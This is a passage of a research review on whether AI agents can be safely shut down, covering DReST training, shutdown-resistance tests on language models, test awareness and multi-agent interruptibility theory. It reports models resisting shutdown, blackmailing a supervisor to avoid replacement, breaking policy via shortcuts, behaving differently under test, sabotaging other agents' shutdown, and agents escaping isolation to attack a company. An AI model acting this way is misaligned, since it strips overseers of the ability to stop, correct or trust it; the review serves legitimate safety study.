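### From one board to new tasks

Thornley and colleagues first trained agents that chose their moves from a table of probabilities on small boards. On the main board, a game ended after four steps unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. Agents trained with an ordinary reward almost always pressed the button. Agents trained with the DReST reward pressed it about half the time, and picked up the best available coin whether or not they pressed it. The reward therefore worked on the boards used for training, but each agent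 was tested only on its own training board, so the results didn't show whether the effects would generalise.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained neural networks with two policy-gradient methods, PPO and A2C, and tested them on unseen boards. An A2C agent had learned to disable the off switch in the 2017 gridworld. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 multiple-choice questions about coins and buttons, and tested it on questions with larger coin values.

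A June 2026 revision of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* includes a harder test. The researchers trained two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 descriptions of jobs such as writing a policy memo. Each description offered a good and a bad result for a short run, and a good and a bad result for a long one. The researchers then tested the models on kinds of job that had not appeared in training.

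| Agent | Tested on | Neutrality without DReST | Neutrality with DReST | Usefulness without DReST | Usefulness with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of probabilities | The training board | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| PPO network | New boards | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| A2C network | New boards | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | New coin values | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
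| Qwen3-8B | New kinds of job | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | New kinds of job | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

For the two larger language models, "without DReST" means before this training. The other agents are compared with agents that had an ordinary reward.

The DReST agents' higher Usefulness on new boards surprised Cullen and colleagues, because the ordinary agents had done better on the training boards. They suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising those boards. A Neutrality of 0.75 is still some way from even chances, because an agent that chose one length 79 per cent of the time would score about that.

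Choosing at random between run lengths matters only if it makes an agent unwilling to interfere with its shutdown, and the results on this are weaker. Llama-3.2-3B was tested on 100 cases in which it could influence a human overseer to run for longer. The version trained with an ordinary reward did so in 91 per cent of cases, and the DReST version in 47 per cent. Influencing the overseer lowered the reward at each length, so a neutral agent would never have done it. A model that had only learned to choose at random would do it about half the time.

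The revised experiments distinguish better between these explanations, using 500 choices like the one about the mayor's speech. DReST training lowered the average probability of interfering from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama-3.1. If the models had merely learned to choose at random, both averages would have moved towards 0.5. Interfering was Qwen's most likely answer in 59 per cent of cases before training and in fewer than 1 per cent afterwards.

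How safe this makes Qwen depends on how people run it. The researchers measured the probability of each answer directly. Qwen will almost never interfere if a user's software always takes the most likely answer, but it will interfere in about three cases out of ten if the software draws answers at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots often do.

The researchers also offered the models ways of extending their run that improved the result at every length. A neutral agent should accept these, and Qwen tended to. Llama-3.1 became reluctant to accept even these, as if it had learned not to change its shutdown time. The two models were trained on the same questions and scored almost the same on new jobs, yet they seem to have learned different rules. Llama's error was cautious in this case, but its scores on the new jobs did not reveal it.

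All of these tests state the lengths and scores and ask for a single choice. The researchers have not yet tried DReST on agents that use a computer over many steps, where the model would have to work out which actions affect its shutdown.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that a neutral agent gives up too much. In his example, a game lasts two steps, and pressing a button extends it to five. Suppose an agent can reach only one coin in two steps but both coins on the board in five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 1.5 coins on average. Yet both get a perfect score for Usefulness, because each collects all it can in the time it has. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 and the ordinary one 100. This gap can grow without limit as the longer game offers more coins.

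He compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail. The tax dodger ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. In the same way, a neutral agent does its best at each length but ignores its power to change the length.

Cullen and colleagues agree that the number of coins collected would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. They reject it as a target because an agent that scored well on it would have to prefer longer lives, and might then resist shutdown. They also expect this choice to sacrifice little usefulness in practice. They advise developers to keep their usual training tasks, add visible ways for the agent to end or extend its run, and apply DReST. Neutrality wouldn't reduce the agent's performance in tasks where it can't affect its shutdown. They have not yet tested how well neutral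 agents do overall when they can affect their shutdown.

In the speech example, the neutral agent expects a score of 6.0 instead of 6.5, and loses the half point only because it won't give anything up to get more time itself. The mayor's staff could prevent this by letting it run for longer. The unlimited losses Thorstad describes arise when nobody does this, or when the agent has to act before anyone can. For instance, if a flat battery counts as a shutdown, a neutral delivery robot won't make a detour to recharge. I think the loss of performance is acceptable for a system whose running time people already manage, but much harder to accept for one that has to look after itself.

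### Does alignment training spread?

DReST trains a simple condition in the hope that it will generalise better than a complicated one. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic later tested how well training on something much more complicated generalises. They wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They ran most of their experiments on older models whose initial training predated the publication of these dilemmas, so that training couldn't have included descriptions of the test.

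Training on about 10,000 examples in which the AI behaved well in similar dilemmas lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also explained its values and reasons lowered it to about 3 per cent, even though the AI took the same kind of action in both sets. With nearly three times as much of this data, the rate fell to about 1 per cent.

A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice, did just as well. The AI had no tools and nothing of its own at stake. This training also gave the best results on a broader check for misaligned behaviour. Its success depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19 per cent.

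Training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results support Thorstad's view that models learn concepts which guide them in new situations. If a model's goal in each new situation were drawn afresh from all those compatible with its training, then training it on advice to other people would be unlikely to change how it responded to its own shutdown. The results also weaken Thornley's case for a simpler target, since the training generalised even though good reasons for action are a very complicated target. Cullen and colleagues plan to compare how well POST and its rivals generalise, but nobody has yet tested the two kinds of training side by side.

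In the same experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the blackmail test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved. Kutasov and colleagues call training so close to the test risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. They also say their own checks can't rule out situations in which even the newer models would do serious harm, and that they don't know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable.

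## What do shutdown tests on current AI models show?

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research ran the best-known test of how language models respond to their own shutdown, and first published it in 2025. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, which each model had to request one at a time. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

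Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. He doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He is more surprised that the models sometimes resisted even when told to allow the shutdown. When the user's message included this instruction, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted in 2 per cent of runs, but Grok 4 resisted in 72 per cent. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67 per cent when the message added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. The rate fell to 2 per cent when Grok 4 was told in the user's message that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

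*The Law of Stop* quotes a finding that putting the instruction to allow shutdown in the system prompt made most models more likely to resist, even though the system prompt, a hidden set of standing instructions, ranks above anything a user types. The paper describes an instruction, however firmly worded, as just one more factor in the model's decision.

### The same test with clearer instructions

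In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda ran a modified version of the maths test, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under their stricter measure, a model complied only if its next step was the request that triggered the shutdown. A model that first tried to hand in its answers or save its results failed, even if it then let the shutdown happen.

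| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once (1,000 runs each) |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

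The clearer instructions also brought o3 and o4-mini to full compliance over 500 runs. Zero failures in 500 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, and zero in 1,000 runs with a rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

The explanation of how to comply mattered because Gemini sometimes did nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. Some apparent failures were therefore attempts to comply. The Google DeepMind team also tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its own version of the test, and they worked less well than the team's wording, so a small change in wording can alter the result. The team doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere. It concludes that the test is good evidence that models could cause accidents by misreading what people want, but weak evidence that they pursue an agenda of their own.

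### Threats of replacement

In the maths test, the shutdown warning came as a direct message. Aengus Lynch and colleagues, in work Anthropic published in 2025, tested what models do when they discover on their own that a shutdown is planned. In the scenario Thorstad describes, Claude Opus 4 could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

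Quartz's *Anthropic's AI model could resort to blackmail* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model often attempted blackmail, but only in exceptional circumstances. Anthropic had built the scenario so that the model's only options were to blackmail someone or accept its replacement. According to *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, some models resorted to blackmail when the threat of replacement was the only pressure on them, and explicit safety warnings in the prompt didn't eliminate the behavior.

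This scenario is closer to the problem of a planner that foresees its shutdown than the maths test was, because the model acted before anyone ordered it to stop. The scenario forced a choice, so the result is a poor guide to how often a model would do this in a real office, where it could also object openly or ask someone else. Anthropic has since trained its models against this behaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues report mixed results.

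### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid such dramatic pressure. They gave ten models seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that policy usually forbade. In one task, the agent had to submit its analyses before its machine went out of service, and the shortcut was to interfere with the shutdown controls. Other shortcuts, such as taking money from another team's budget, had nothing to do with shutdown. Each model did every task three times under each of eight sets of conditions, making 1,680 runs in total.

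The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Policy allowed the shortcut in about 18 of the 86 runs, so the number that broke the rules is slightly lower.

Comparisons between conditions are more informative. When policy forbade the shortcut, models took it in 4 of 210 runs if the official procedure worked and in 37 if the researchers had blocked that procedure. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference, and adding existential stakes changed the count by about one run. When policy allowed the shortcut, models took it in about 17 of 210 runs if it helped with the task and in about one if it didn't.

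Ignorance of the rules explains few of these cases. In 83 runs, the researchers found clear evidence that the model took a shortcut to complete its task. The model had tried the official procedure first in 74 of these runs, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the relevant limits before it acted.

### Stopping a coding agent partway through

*ShutdownMod*, from October 2026, tests only shutdown. Its researchers took recordings of coding agents at work, inserted a request to stop at some point in each, and asked a model to continue from there. The requests took six forms, including a plain order to stop and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature that showed whether the request came from its authorised operator. The researchers counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused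 or went on with its task.

The researchers tested seven models on recorded sessions with real developers and on two sets of benchmark tasks, one on software bugs and one on command-line work, collecting 63,000 responses in total. They also ran a smaller version of the benchmark tests without the signature check. In a separate test, they hid fake stop requests in files that the agent had to read, and the right response was to keep working.

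| Model | Software bugs | Command line | Real sessions | Command line, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
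| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The first four columns of figures give the share of non-compliant responses. With the signature check, the closed models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic nearly always stopped. These included Grok 4.6, although Grok 4 had resisted most in the maths test. The two tests differ too much to show that xAI solved the problem.

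An agent that keeps working after a stop request it can't verify isn't always at fault. Developers want agents to ignore commands that outsiders have planted in files or web pages, and a stop request in plain text can look like a planted command. Fable 5 ignored 31 of the 32 fake requests but also 23 per cent of the real ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed most of both. When Fable 5 could verify that a request was real, it almost always complied. A reliable way to prove who sent a stop request may therefore improve an off switch as much as changing the model would.

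ShutdownMod measured only what the models tried to do. The software blocked any task commands, and a reply of "stop" didn't switch anything off. *The Law of Stop* points out that a model's output has no effect until the program running the model acts on it. A company that controls this program may be able to halt the system even if the model refuses. An agent that persuaded its operator never to ask for a shutdown would get a perfect score on ShutdownMod, so the test can't detect such an agent.

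### Why do the models carry on?

One explanation is that the instructions confuse the model. When a user asks for answers to a list of problems and also announces a shutdown, the two orders conflict, and the model has to guess which matters more. The rise from 84 to 100 per cent compliance in the Google DeepMind experiment supports this explanation. In ShutdownMod's real sessions, 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant responses agreed to stop but chose the "postpone" action, which also supports it.

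But confusion doesn't explain every failure. One of the six requests in the same sessions read "Stop now, please. Do not continue with the task." This leaves little doubt that stopping takes priority over the task, yet Qwen failed to comply in 18.2 per cent of cases. Doubt about the sender can't explain all the failures either, because 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses in these sessions came after the software had confirmed the signature.

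Many of these results fit a drive to finish the task. *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, the 2026 version of the paper by Schlatter and colleagues, takes this view. All three models in the Google DeepMind experiment complied fully when the shutdown came after they had finished their work. In ShutdownMod, about a quarter of the non-compliant responses in real sessions put the task first. When one budget warning ordered Kimi K3 to stop, it decided to finish its fix quickly before the budget ran out. On the software bugs, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of a recording to 1.2 per cent near the end, where more responses described the work as nearly finished.

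A self-preserving model, one that values its own continued operation apart from any task, should resist shutdown even when its work is done, and resist more when the threat is greater. Gemini 2.5 Pro did neither, although it could still have a weaker preference that gives way to clear instructions. The blackmail scenario is better evidence for self-preservation, since the threat of replacement was sometimes enough on its own to prompt blackmail. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues (2023) found that models with more training on human feedback stated a stronger wish to avoid shutdown. But the paper warns that a model's choice to keep running in a test doesn't demonstrate a motive to survive.

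A reader of the Google DeepMind article objected that a drive to finish the task is still a reason for concern. The reader argued that the models work out that staying on is useful for their task but give more weight to explicit instructions. This reasoning could become stronger as models take on longer tasks, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that is useful for a task. One of the researchers replied that reasoning about one task differs from a general tendency to stay on, and that the former is enough to explain their results.

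Evidence that a model has no survival drive doesn't refute the original argument for shutdown resistance, because Russell's coffee robot has no wish to survive either. The robot resists only because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off. If a model resists only to finish its task, people can stop it safely once the task is done or when a clear instruction outranks the task. A model with a general tendency to stay on would still resist in both cases.

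### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently in a suspected test than in real use, so test results can overstate or understate its resistance to shutdown. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had no advance instruction to comply, a third of its failures to do so included written reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. When it had been told to comply, the share rose to 89 per cent. Gemini may have treated getting past the shutdown as the puzzle, so these runs could overstate how often it would resist a real shutdown.

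A model can also look safer than it is if it recognises that it is being tested. In *Instrumental Choices*, a Gemini model reasoned that it would fail an alignment test if it broke the policy. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 11 clear cases of a model recognising a test, and in 10 of them the model didn't take the shortcut. Models avoided the shortcut at a similar rate across all runs, 95 per cent, so these cases don't show that recognition changed their behaviour. Models may also recognise a test without writing that down.

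For ShutdownMod, two other models rated how likely each transcript was to come from a test. Adding the shutdown request raised the average score of real developers' sessions from 0.43 to 0.79, so the request itself is a strong clue that the session is a test. But transcripts of real use in a separate collection averaged 0.81, so by this measure the altered sessions looked about as natural as real ones. The benchmark tasks scored about 0.95 or higher.

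In summaries of their own checks, Anthropic and OpenAI report broad measures of misbehaviour but no separate rate for shutdown resistance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses inside the company. In those cases it was trying to complete a user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of an independent goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

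Both companies also describe limits to what such checks can detect. Anthropic found that during reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 often reasoned about how a grader would score it, even when nobody had mentioned a grader. By the end of training aimed at good behaviour, this happened in about 5 per cent of attempts. OpenAI says that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that a model that doesn't fail in tests isn't necessarily reliable. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, raises the concern that Astra may behave well in order to pass the tests. Anthropic's later Mythos 5.2 is even better at acting covertly, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), although the company still rates the risk from misalignment as low.

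### Thorstad's four cautions

Some researchers argue from these experiments to a much larger danger. Current systems sometimes resist shutdown, so future systems probably will too, including when their actions are leading to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad thinks critics can accept that current and future systems will sometimes resist. He objects to the step from there to catastrophe, and gives four reasons why the maths test doesn't support it:

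- The models were solving maths problems, and nothing they did could cause serious harm.
- It was one study of one task, which is a weak basis for a broad conclusion.
- After clearer instructions, the problem lay mostly with Grok 4, which already had a reputation for unusually high safety risks. Results for the other twelve models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance.
- Still clearer instructions removed the effect in the models that Google DeepMind tested.

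The objection about a single task is weaker now that *Instrumental Choices* and *ShutdownMod* have added many tasks and newer models. Both found some resistance under ordinary conditions, though much less than the maths test did. Thorstad's point about Grok 4 also needs qualifying. All three of the most capable models usually resisted when they weren't told to allow shutdown, so their good behaviour depended on someone giving that instruction. Google DeepMind achieved full compliance, but it did not test Grok 4, the model that resisted most.

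His first objection is still the strongest. No test here put a model in a situation where continuing would cause a catastrophe, and a model that ignores a stop request to finish a bug fix might well respond differently if told that lives were at stake. It might also try harder to continue if it valued its goal more. ShutdownMod gave its models ordinary user tasks, so its results are weak evidence of how a system that had acquired a harmful goal in training would behave.

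### What this means for the 2016 proofs

These results don't refute Orseau and Armstrong's theorems, because nobody trained the models under the theorems' conditions, such as endless exploration. The tests also don't measure the lasting effect of past interruptions. Showing a trained model one shutdown message can reveal whether it resists, but not why. The model might have learned to resist from training attempts that a length limit cut short, or from human writing about machines that resist shutdown, or it might have inferred during the test that it couldn't finish its task if it were shut down.

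An agent could meet the 2016 definition and still fail the maths test, because the definition covers only overrides and the shutdown script, like a power cut, isn't one. Conversely, a model could obey every stop request in ShutdownMod but fail the definition because it has learned to prefer kinds of work in which people seldom interrupt it.

In a direct test, researchers would train two groups of copies of the same model on the same tasks but interrupt only one group, then compare how often each avoids situations where people can step in. If the training method is safely interruptible, the difference should disappear as training continues. Riedl and Harrison made a similar comparison, but only for a Q-learning agent on a small board.

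The existing tests show that making a model capable and helpful doesn't automatically make it behave safely around an off switch. When current models comply, they seem to do so for a different reason than the agents in the proofs. Orseau and Armstrong's agents leave overrides out of their calculations, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted shutdown reliably only after the researchers told it that shutdown took priority, or once it had finished its work.

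## What changes when many agents and many copies run at once?

The tests of current models involve one model and its own off switch. Orseau and Armstrong's proofs also cover a single learner, and they assume the button reaches it. But companies now run groups of AI agents in which some assign work and others do or check it. Interrupting one agent changes the environment of all the others, and a signal that stops one copy may leave the rest running.

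### Two cars on a narrow road

El Mhamdi and colleagues explain the first of these problems with two self-driving cars that keep learning as they drive. Each car earns reward for reaching its destination quickly and loses a little for getting too close to the car ahead. Adam sits in the front car and Bob in the one behind, and the road is too narrow for Bob to pass. Without interruptions, the cars learn to drive fast and keep a large distance between them.

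Suppose Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars and reduces their reward. He won't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because it might hit him. Bob's car therefore gets more reward by tailgating, since it loses less to the small penalty for closeness than it would to the stops. Adam's controls still work, but with Bob's car so close, he is afraid to use them even when he sees snow on the road.

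Bob's car learned from Adam's interruptions of the other car and was never interrupted itself, so teaching each car to ignore its own interruptions would not help. The 2016 proof that Q-learning can be safely interrupted assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the agent's own action. With two cars, they also depend on the other car, whose behaviour changes as it learns and as Adam intervenes.

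### A definition without an optimal policy

The 2016 definition compares an agent with the best possible policy. With several learners, there may be no fixed policy to compare it with, because the best way for Bob's car to drive depends on how Adam's car drives. Even in simple games, learning agents may never settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could gain by changing only its own.

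El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic safe interruptibility*, which looks at each step of learning instead of the final result. A group of agents has this property if two conditions hold for every way of triggering interruptions and every interruption policy:

1. The overrides can become fully reliable over time (θ tends to 1) while the agents still try every action in every state infinitely often.
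2. Once we know all the agents' tables, the state and the action, the chance of each possible update to a table doesn't depend on θ.

If Q̃ₜ stands for all the tables at time t, the second condition is

P(Qₜ₊₁ | Q̃ₜ, s, a, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ | Q̃ₜ, s, a).

An agent that takes a given action in a given state then learns what it would have learned if no agent could be interrupted. This guarantee is weaker than the one from 2016 because it doesn't ensure that the agents end up behaving well. It also allows a subtler bias, since interruptions can make some updates more frequent than others. If the agents could settle into several patterns of behaviour, this may push them towards one.

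Exploration is harder with many agents. In the worst case, people try to interrupt all m agents at every step, and some combinations of actions occur only if every override fails and every agent explores at once. In one published schedule, the chance that an agent explores and the chance that an override fails each shrink as 1/n^(1/m) on the nth visit to a state. This appears to be a mistake, because the chance that all m agents explore while all m overrides fail then shrinks as 1/n². The sum of those chances over all visits is finite, so the agents might stop trying that combination. Letting each chance shrink as 1/n^(1/(2m)) fixes the argument, and with one agent it gives the 2016 schedule.

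The repaired schedule is very slow for large groups. With both constants set to 1, it takes 10,000 visits to a state for each override to become 99 per cent reliable with one agent, 100 million with two and 10⁴⁰ with ten.

### Agents that see what the others do

A joint action learner keeps a separate estimate for every combination of actions. Bob's car would have one estimate for "keep close while Adam's car brakes" and another for "keep close while Adam's car drives on". An interruption changes which combination occurs but not what follows from it. A single Q-learning agent is safe to interrupt for the same reason, and El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this safety extends to a group of joint action learners. Ordinary Sarsa fails again because it learns from the next action, which an override may have chosen.

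The drawback is the size of the tables. Five agents with ten actions each need 100,000 entries per state. Every agent must also be able to observe what all the others did.

Even correct tables may not be enough, because an agent has to choose its action without knowing what the others will do. If Bob's car has learned from experience to predict that Adam's car never brakes with another car close behind, that prediction reintroduces the bias. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this and say the definition would then have to cover everything the agent uses to choose its actions.

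### Agents that see only their own actions

Engineers often use independent learners, which estimate only the value of their own actions and treat other agents as part of the environment. These learners take less computation to train, but El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that they don't have dynamic safe interruptibility, even when they use Q-learning.

Their proof uses a game in which agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they match and nothing otherwise. At every step, people try to make A choose 0 and B choose 1, and each override works with probability θ. Suppose that B, left to itself, would choose 0 nine times in ten. (The proof uses a B that favours 1, but the distortion is easier to see this way.) Without overrides, choosing 0 earns A an average of 0.9. With θ = 0.9, B chooses 0 only when its override fails, so the average is

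0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

A now learns to prefer 1, although neither the game nor B's own policy has changed.

The fix is to tell every agent after each step whether any agent was interrupted, and to have them all discard the step if so. They then learn only from the one step in a hundred on which both overrides fail. B chooses 0 on nine in ten of those steps, so A's estimate returns to 0.9.

Discarding interrupted steps works here because the agents drop only single steps, and because each override depends only on the current state and a random draw, not on how the step turns out. The similar method that failed for a single agent deleted interrupted histories, which made a bad action look good. If people marked a step as interrupted because of where it led, the agents would learn to treat that place as unreachable. For example, if a passenger grabs the wheel when the car starts to skid, the log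 should leave out the steps in which the passenger steers but keep the step that led to the skid.

Discarding every step on which any agent is interrupted loses more data as the group grows. If overrides affect each agent on a tenth of its steps, independently of the others, ten agents can keep 35 per cent of their data, but a hundred can keep only about 0.003 per cent. Every agent also has to receive notice of every interruption. One company can arrange this in its own warehouse, but agents belonging to rival companies would need a shared signal.

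The theorems cover agents that learn with tables, not neural networks. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into, at the expense of other states. They expect that replaying more data from long uninterrupted stretches would solve this, but they did not test it.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that a group doesn't necessarily have the safety properties of its members, and gives corrigibility as an example. Independent Q-learners are a proven case of this, since each meets the new definition when it learns alone but a pair does not.

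### When someone falsifies what the agent sees

The 2016 proof for Q-learning also assumes that the agent sees its situation correctly. *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) adds an adversary who can change what the agent observes. The adversary can stand for an attacker, a faulty sensor or a software bug. The paper also drops the assumption that people can interrupt the agent in every state.

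In their example, an agent moves between three states, and people can interrupt it only in y.

| State | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| x | Earn 15, go to y | Lose 1, stay in x |
| y | Earn 0.1, go to z | Earn 0.1, go to x |
| z | Lose 30, stay in z | Earn 16, go to y |

The best policy alternates between y and z, which earns 16.1 every two steps. Then the adversary makes z look like y. The agent arrives in z, believes it is in y, takes action a and loses 30. It still believes it is in y, so it takes action a again, and nobody can interrupt it there.

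Occasional random choices would let the agent escape. If it picks b by chance once in 50 steps, it gets back to y after about 50 steps on average, and people can then intervene. But the 2016 theorem requires random choices to become ever rarer, so the later the attack comes, the longer the agent is likely to stay trapped.

Random choices can also hurt the agent when there is no adversary, because a wrong choice in z carries a penalty of 30. With these rewards, if the chance of a wrong choice is above one in 30, the agent does better by avoiding z and moving back and forth between y and x. Designers therefore have to balance the chance of following the best policy against the chance of escaping from danger.

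Åslund and colleagues propose that an agent keep some randomness in its choices forever but never take particular actions, such as driving off the road. They show that such an agent need not learn to avoid interruptions. A self-driving car designed this way would sometimes vary its route, so an attacker who sent it false traffic reports could not be sure of luring it down a forest track into an ambush.

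An adversary can also manipulate the person who would interrupt the agent. In another of their examples, someone changes the car's playlist to music that encourages speed, and the passenger becomes less willing to brake. The agent and the button both work as designed, and the passenger doesn't notice the influence.

### Agents that interfere with another agent's shutdown

The agents in these theorems respond to interruptions only after learning from them. Language models can react to a shutdown they have only read about, including another model's. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found models using deception, data theft and sabotage to keep other models running. The researchers called this "peer preservation".

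In a later experiment, researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford tested 17 models. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), a German trade report, groups of agents sabotaged the mechanism for shutting down another agent in 38.3 per cent of runs, compared with 8.4 per cent of control runs. The headline in Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) describes a different behaviour, in which agents sabotage their own shutdown.

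The researchers gave the agents no task to finish and only asked them to explore their surroundings. Unfinished work therefore can't explain the interference, although it explains much of the resistance in tests of single models. Several changes to the set-up affected how often it happened:

| Change | Effect on sabotage |
|---|---|
| More agents took part | Rose |
| The shutdown seemed more final | Rose |
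| The instructions forbade interference | Fell, but did not disappear |
| The agent facing shutdown was a stranger to the group | Fell |
| The surroundings presented shutdown as routine | Fell considerably |
| The agents had an unrelated task | Almost disappeared |
| The agents' task itself triggered the shutdown | Rose again |

The effect of an unrelated task suggests that 38.3 per cent is a poor estimate for agents doing ordinary work. Agents with nothing to do except look around are more likely to find a shutdown script and tamper with it. The last row is more worrying for companies that want AI agents to supervise and shut down other agents, because that work would resemble the condition in which sabotage returned.

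The cause is unclear, though a script that an agent has sabotaged is broken whatever the cause. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports a suggestion that the apparent loyalty in the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study may be statistical mimicry of how people behave. In the same article, the researcher Peter Wallich prefers the view that "models are just doing weird things". Mimicry would fit the Stuttgart and Oxford results quite well, since people also stand up for colleagues more readily than for strangers and object less to routine events.

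If a partner's work increases an agent's reward, the agent's best policy may include keeping the partner running. The 2016 definition of safe interruptibility would not rule this out, because it covers only overrides of the agent's own actions.

### When no single button reaches everything

Orseau and Armstrong's button replaces the actions of one agent. An AI system may instead run as many copies in several data centres, and some copies may have started sub-agents or hold passwords for other companies' services. *The Law of Stop* says that control over such a system is divided among the model's developer, cloud providers, the businesses that deploy it and its users. Stopping the system at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

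Small chances of failure add up across copies. Suppose a stop command has an independent 99 per cent chance of reaching each of 100 copies. The chance that it reaches them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the one or two copies still running can start new ones, the group may recover.

Real failures are rarely independent, and a company that serves a model from its own computers can often cut off every user at once. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and it finished restoring access on July 1. Nobody can cut off every user of a model whose weights people have downloaded to their own machines.

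*The Law of Stop* describes an incident in which the people who noticed a problem didn't control its source. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents set up their own message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and broke out onto the internet. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents.

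Independent investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the program that scored their test. The incident is therefore evidence that agents can get past the barriers around them, but not that these agents were trying to avoid shutdown.

### Putting the switch outside the agent

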